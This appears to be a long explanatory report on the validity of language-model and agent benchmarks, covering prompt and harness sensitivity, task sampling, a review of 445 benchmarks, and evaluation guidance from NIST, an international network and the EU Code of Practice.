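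*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin et al., 2025) compared HELM's fixed prompt with the best of several prompting methods for each of six models. Using the best method raised scores by an average of 6 points and changed the models' rankings on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patients' notes, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34.0% to 21.0% under the fixed prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude led 35.3% to 34.7%.

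Almost all the improvement came from asking models to reason step by step, which the fixed prompt had not done. Average accuracy was 61.4% with a plain prompt similar to the fixed one and 66.2% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Automatic optimization then added only 0.1 points. o3-mini already reasons before it answers, so it had less to gain. The fixed prompt had given o3-mini an advantage, but a better fixed prompt would have removed most of that advantage without being tailored to each model.

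Tailoring a prompt also risks fitting it to the test. When many prompts are tried, the best one's score is partly luck. The choice of prompts can also change how models rank. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an experiment in which any of six models could be put first by a suitable choice of prompts. Worked examples can also leak answers. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), other researchers found that an official agent for tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, loaded examples that overlapped with the test.

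Aali and colleagues optimized their prompts without using the test questions, but they then reported each model's highest-scoring method on the test, which slightly favours lucky results. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing each model's prompt on separate practice questions, spending the same effort on every model, and running the test once.

Agents raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the harness matters as well as the prompt. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in results, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. For one model, Kimi K3, the choice of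 harness doubled the tokens used per solved task but barely changed accuracy. Newer models may depend less on the harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, scores on software repair ranged over 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only about 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 taken together.

Whether the harness is a source of error depends on what the evaluator is comparing. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. The coefficients were between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves, regardless of harness. A buyer choosing between two finished products can therefore trust these rankings much more than a researcher can when asking which model is better.

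Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the coefficients for models by at most 0.10, because most of the benchmarks' remaining uncertainty comes from testing so few harnesses. For claims about agent tasks in general, variety helps more. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75.

### How many tasks reproduce a benchmark's verdict

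Running an agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive, so evaluators would like to stop early. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) used published results to find out when they could. The results for every task were already known, so Huang could replay each comparison between two agents as if the evaluator had seen only some of the results.

The replay reveals the tasks in a random order, pauses after a given share of them, and resamples the results so far. It gives a verdict only if no more than 5% of the resamples contradict that verdict and the tasks seen include every group, such as each software project, roughly in proportion to its size. Otherwise the comparison stays unresolved. Huang repeated this for hundreds of random orders and compared the verdicts with those from the full benchmark.

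A share of the tasks counts as sufficient if it meets three conditions. The verdict must be wrong in at most 5% of cases, both when the full benchmark favours the tested agent and when it does not. At most 5% of cases may end in a verdict without the required mix of tasks, and at most 25% may stay unresolved. Without the limit on unresolved cases, a procedure could look accurate by deciding only the easy comparisons.

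| Benchmark | Tasks compared | Share needed to detect any lead | Share needed for a lead above 5 points | Share needed for a lead above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | about 496 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repair) | about 300 | not reached by 95% | 55% | 35% |

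When a subset of tasks was insufficient, it was usually because it left too many comparisons unresolved, rather than because it gave too many wrong verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks kept errors within the limit but left 94% of comparisons unresolved. This is partly because a random selection often contains too few tasks from some software project to meet the required mix. When Huang allowed each project to fall one task short, 75% of SWE-bench Lite became enough to detect any lead. The tau-bench figures are less certain than the others because they come from only four agents.

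Choosing the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it never had the required mix and produced several wrong verdicts.

All these percentages measure agreement with a fixed benchmark, and Huang makes no claim about performance on future tasks. Even on the full benchmark, an agent may win by chance. On SWE-bench Lite, an agent can win by one task out of 300, or 0.3 percentage points. If two agents get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 2.6 points as an estimate of the difference on similar tasks, so a one-task lead is poor evidence that the winner is better at repairing software. On AppWorld, about 88 tasks are usually enough to predict which agent will win on all 585, but finding out which agent is better with apps in general would require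 testing them on apps that AppWorld does not include.

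## Current practice and official guidance

Published benchmarks rarely include the evidence needed to support broad capability claims. Bean and colleagues reviewed how often benchmark designers collect this evidence. Governments have begun to issue guidance on testing AI models, some of it taken almost word for word from that review.

### How 29 reviewers read 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. GPT-4o mini then screened out articles that did not concern capabilities, reported no results for language models, or needed audio or video. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and accepted 445.

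The team tested the automatic screening on 50 human-labelled articles, and its F1 score was 84%. This score falls when the screening keeps unsuitable articles or drops suitable ones, so the review may be missing several dozen benchmarks that belonged in it.

One expert answered the review's questions about each benchmark. A second sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked the result. The team reviewed 46 randomly chosen papers twice to measure agreement between reviewers, which averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers with that level of agreement would give the same answer about 76% of the time. Reviewers can easily check whether a paper reports error bars, but the percentages are rough for questions that require judgement, such as whether a definition is contested.

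### What they found about breadth

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Treats the phenomenon as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Chooses instances only by convenience | 12.3% |
| Chooses at least some instances at random | 17.1% |
| Scores answers only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
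| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Among the benchmarks that defined their phenomenon, 47.8% used a definition that other researchers would dispute, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Some designers define a phenomenon as a combination of abilities, such as "agentic capabilities", which includes recognizing what the user wants and producing structured output. Readers cannot tell from a single score which of these abilities is missing. Bean and colleagues advise measuring each one separately.

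Convenience sampling, which means using whatever data are easily available, was the only sampling method for 12.3% of benchmarks and part of the method for another 27.0%. The usual standard error assumes random sampling, but few designers sampled randomly at all, and only 7.0% of benchmarks used random sampling alone.

Many benchmarks also depend on one answer format. Bean and colleagues report that 18.5% used only multiple choice, 17.8% only free response, 13.2% only short answers of a few words, and 8.6% only structured output such as computer-readable data. These benchmarks, 58% of the total, are all open to mono-method bias. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

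The figure of 53.4% for validity evidence is generous because it includes cases where designers merely suggested that their benchmark captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third of the articles compared their benchmark with others that measure similar phenomena, which is the minimum needed to check convergent validity.

Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their review has limits. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals, and most papers had only one main reviewer. It also counts every benchmark once, however widely it is used. The review is therefore good evidence about the benchmarks academics produced up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the tests developers cite when they release a model in late 2026.

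### Eight recommendations

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist:

1. Define the phenomenon, and state which parts of it the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that phenomenon, controlling for other skills that affect the score.
3. Choose instances that represent the task, including variations such as reworded questions.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
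5. Test for contamination, and keep some instances private.
6. Report uncertainty, and justify the sample size.
7. Analyze the models' errors to see whether they come from the intended phenomenon.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure.

None of these sets a minimum number of tasks, formats or instances. Bean and colleagues do not expect every benchmark to satisfy every item, but they ask designers to publish the completed checklist and explain what they skipped.

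Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K. The benchmark's creators named arithmetic as a possible confounder and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would make this part of the benchmark, for example by letting every model submit an expression such as "14 + 2 × 14" for the scoring program to evaluate. They would also add reworded questions and separate the effects of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but that its link to logical reasoning needs a clearer explanation. The developer with the 1,000 word problems could expect a similar conclusion.

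### Guidance from the US, the EU and an international network

In January 2026, NIST published a draft called NIST AI 800-2 for technical staff who test models with automatically scored benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement, presents the practices as preliminary and voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a separate draft about uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task. ("SI", for super intelligence, is now the US government's term for AI.)

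The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document builds on the NIST draft and still links to that version. Its advice is for outside evaluators, mainly those who use existing benchmarks. It was the network's first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

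The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Its Safety and Security chapter, which is for developers of the models that pose the most serious risks, covers model evaluations in Appendix 3. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing brings a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. Developers may also comply in other ways, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, which gave 2 August 2026 as the date enforcement would begin.

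| | US draft | Network guidance | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Advice to outside evaluators | Commits developers that sign |
| Construct | Define the objectives, then choose benchmarks that meet them | Define the construct, its scope and its parts | Show that results hold in the test and outside it |
| Instances | Weigh repeated trials against cost | Prefer diverse instances and use a power analysis | "Large enough" samples are one way to show rigour |
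| Prompts | Consider how sensitive scores are to the prompt | Improve prompts on separate data and record each change | Use prompts and tools that bring out what the model can do |
| Reporting | Give standard errors or confidence intervals, and qualify claims | Give uncertainty, settings and full logs | Keep detailed records for the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |

The network follows Bean and colleagues most closely, repeating almost word for word their checklist's advice to define the construct precisely, state what is excluded, measure the parts separately and give a rationale for each task. Like Campbell and Fiske, it recommends variety, so that a peculiarity shared by the test items is less likely to affect the result. But its guidance excludes the interpretation of results and most questions specific to agents. An evaluator could therefore follow all this advice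 and still claim, based on one benchmark, that a model can reason mathematically.

Appendix 3 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but does not mention construct validity by name. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test. The Code suggests several ways to show this, including statistical power and repeated runs under varied conditions, but a developer need not use all of them. External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model will behave outside the test. A developer may show this by documenting the test environment, its diversity and its differences from real use. In the same year, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices for the same three qualities from machine learning, psychology, biology and other fields.

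Neither the network nor Appendix 3 specifies a minimum number of tasks, prompts or instances, though Appendix 3 does give numbers for other matters. For example, it describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations and counts three years of relevant work as a qualification for evaluators. The number of tasks, prompts or instances needed depends on the claim, so a universal minimum would make little sense.

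### What the guidance says about prompts

The network mainly wants evaluators to find a prompt that brings out what a model can do without fitting the prompt to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five instances for exploration, 70% to 80% of the instances to improve the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at that last group while they are still making changes.

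This protects against prompts that score well by chance but makes the score less precise. If the developer with 1,000 word problems kept 200 to 300 for the final test, the standard error of a 73.5% score would rise from 1.4 points to between 2.5 and 3.1. With the same split, a benchmark of 100 problems would have a standard error of 8 to 10 points. The network accepts that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that a large benchmark need not devote as large a share to tuning.

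An evaluator who follows this procedure ends up with one well-chosen prompt and no estimate of how much the score depends on it. The NIST draft comes closer to addressing this problem by acknowledging that a statistical analysis may leave out the prompt format even though changing the format can affect the results. The statistical models in NIST's later AI 800-3 can distinguish accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions, but an evaluator would still have to run several prompts to estimate the effect of wording.

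### When benchmarks decide how much testing a model gets

Under the Code, benchmark scores can also reduce how much testing a developer must do. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a model it classifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already met certain conditions. To qualify, the new model must, among other things, score no higher than the old one, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general capability and of the risk in question. The developer must also have no other reason to expect greater risk, and must leave a safety margin for measurement errors.

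A narrow choice of benchmarks favours the developer here, because the comparison will miss improvements in abilities the benchmarks do not cover. Chance can also hide an improvement. Suppose both models get about 75% of a benchmark's 200 questions right, and their results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. If the new model is really three percentage points better, it will still score no higher about one time in six. With two such benchmarks whose errors are independent, it will score no higher on both only about 3% of the time. The Code requires the condition to hold on all the benchmarks used, so each additional benchmark makes a mistaken exemption less likely, but the Code does not specify how many to use.

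### The request to measure reliability

The guidance mostly concerns a model's average or best performance. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University ask NIST to make reliability a separate objective. They divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way across repeated runs, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm those failures cause.

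Researchers tested 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled broken connections and malformed data well, but failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

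They object in particular that the draft treats repeated trials as an optional setting. They ran every task five times and would make repetition, rephrased prompts and deliberate faults in the test environment basic parts of the procedure. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks has the same accuracy as one that fails 30% of the time on every task, but the first would succeed in all five runs on 70% of the tasks and the second on only about 17%. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but the second could fail on any task.

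Five runs are enough to show this difference across a whole benchmark, but not to certify an agent on a single task. Five successes out of five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55%. The claim that reliability is independent of capability also needs qualifying, because an agent that succeeds on nearly everything has little room to be inconsistent.

The comment also shows how errors in a benchmark can distort a measure of reliability. Some answer keys were wrong on tau-bench, the test of customer-service agents, so an agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success. Asking evaluators to report more measures will therefore not help much unless someone also checks the answer keys.

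### What developers report

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". These evaluations measure how likely a model is to contribute to harm, not what it can do. But the safety claim has the same weakness as a capability claim, because it extends beyond the tests used. To judge it, a reader needs to know how many tests there were and whether they shared a method.

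*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, compares eight developers' reports on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the elicitation requirements in the EU Code. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

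One success in five attempts can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but not that it does so reliably. A good account of elicitation also doesn't show that a test covers the capability, because a developer could carefully adjust the tools, prompts and token limits and still base a claim about a model's biology capabilities on only one benchmark.

The network's advice would make such gaps easier to see. A developer who followed it for the 1,000 word problems would report which prompts were tried and discarded, how many problems were used for tuning, how uncertain the final score is, and which parts of mathematics were left out. Under the EU Code, regulators would receive detailed records, but developers must publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive information. The public may therefore be unable to check how broad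 the evidence is, even when a developer complies.

### The case against heavier requirements

More thorough testing takes more time and money. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, note that modern benchmark collections often contain hundreds of thousands of questions. A model may take days or weeks to answer them, and grading can take hundreds of hours of human work or cost thousands of dollars. Asking each question five times in each of ten wordings would multiply the number of answers by 50.

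Truong and colleagues propose adaptive testing as a way to evaluate models with fewer questions. They first use existing results to estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability, assuming that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the two. They then give a new model only the questions that are most informative at its estimated ability. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the ability estimates had a 0.99 correlation with average scores and ranked the models in the same order.

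That agreement is not evidence of construct validity, because this statistical model necessarily ranks AI models by their number of correct answers when they all answer the same questions. Adaptive testing can reduce the number of instances an evaluator needs, but it cannot make up for missing tasks or prompt formats.

However, a benchmark can sometimes cover more tasks and formats without collecting more answers. Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-designed set of instances can be more valid than a large one and cheaper to run. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained precision by spreading the same 1,000 answers over more tasks and formats. Most of the expense comes from writing and checking the new tasks. Long tasks are especially expensive, as METR found when it tried to time people on them.

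Another objection is that results from a changed benchmark cannot be compared with past ones. METR's estimates for the same models shifted when it enlarged its suite. An evaluator who broadens a test every year may be unable to tell whether models have improved. The network wants scoring to stay the same for all models under comparison, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For revised benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend running models on both the old and new versions and reporting the difference. This preserves the comparison for a while, but costs more than running one version.

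A benchmark may become too easy for leading models before anyone has validated it. For example, a two-year study comparing GLUE scores with performance in real use would have finished after this had happened. Designers could instead validate a procedure for producing new instances and tasks, so that the validation remains useful when they replace the questions. But they would have to check that the harder tasks it produces still measure the same capability.

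These costs are hardest on small evaluation teams. The network doesn't specify which of its practices these teams should prioritize, or whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Paperwork is also a burden, because developers often have to fill in checklists with information they have already put in other documents.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, recommends matching the effort spent on safety evaluations to the risk. Only models that exceed a capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would undergo the most rigorous and costly evaluations. This would spare most developers the expense, but it makes the threshold test more important, because a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and skip those evaluations if the test covers too little of the capability.
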